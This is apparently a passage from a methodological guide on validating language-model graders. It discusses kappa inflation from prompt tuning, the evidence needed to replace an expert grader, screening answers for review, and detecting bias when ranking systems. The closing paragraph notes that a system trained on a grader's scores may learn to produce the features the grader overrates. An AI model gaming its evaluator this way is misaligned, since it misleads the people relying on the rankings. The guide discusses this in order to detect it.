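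Tuning the prompt on the test answers inflates kappa. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true linear kappa of 0.65, on the same 100 answers, and each measured kappa has a standard error of about 0.05. If half of the sampling variance is common to all the prompts because they grade the same answers, the best prompt will show a kappa of about 0.72 on average. On new answers, its average will be 0.65.

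### Replacing an expert

Replacing an expert requires the most evidence, because nobody will correct the model's errors. The model should pass an equivalence or non-inferiority test against the human baseline, and the answers used in the test should resemble those the model will grade in practice. If a decision depends on whether a grade passes a cutoff, the model has to meet the same standard at that cutoff. Rare serious cases need their own test.

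By these standards, even a kappa of 0.80 for the hundred-answer table would not justify replacing the expert, because the table has no human baseline. If a model does pass, an expert should still regrade a random sample of the answers it graded from time to time, since the material or the model may change.

A team can also replace experts with a model for only some kinds of answers. Marston and colleagues suggest spot checks for interviews that a model codes as food or medical needs, and systematic human review for those it codes as safety, discrimination, income or sanitation. But an interview coded as food may contain a safety problem that the model missed, a gap they partly recognize, so the spot checks have to be large enough to find such cases.

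### Screening answers for review

A screening model selects which answers an expert will read. It must catch nearly all the serious cases, but many false alarms are tolerable, so a low kappa may be acceptable.

Suppose a different model flags 100 of the 500 medical answers, including all 20 severe ones. It disagrees with the expert on 80 answers, against 112 expected by chance, so its kappa for this yes/no decision is 0.29, which is "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. But an expert can find every severe answer by reading only the 100 flagged ones instead of all 500. For this purpose, the model is far better than the grader with a linear kappa of 0.72 would be if the team flagged the answers that grader scored 4.

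That grader can also screen answers if the team lowers the cutoff. It gave 121 answers a 3 or 4, including 16 of the 20 severe ones. Adding its 2s would catch all 20, but the expert would then have to read 303 answers.

A team that uses the model for screening should report the share of serious cases the model flags, with a confidence interval, and the share of answers the expert has to read. The expert should also read a random sample of the answers the model didn't flag, because otherwise the team won't find out about the serious cases it misses.

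### Ranking systems

The requirements are different when a team ranks systems by their average grade. A model that grades every answer half a point too high doesn't change the ranking, because the error cancels out when the team subtracts one average from another. Random errors affect the averages less as the number of answers grows. With 400 answers per system and random errors as large as those in the hundred-answer table, the difference between two averages would typically be off by about 0.05 of a grade.

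Collecting more data does not reduce errors that favor one system. If a model grades long answers too generously, more data will only make a team more confident that the wordier system is better. The essential check is to have experts grade a sample of answers from every system and compare the model's average error across systems. A model can fail this check even if its grades are very stable.

A team should repeat the check when it adds a new system, especially one trained on the grader's scores. Such a system may have learned to produce the features that the grader overrates, and a check on earlier systems' answers would not detect this.
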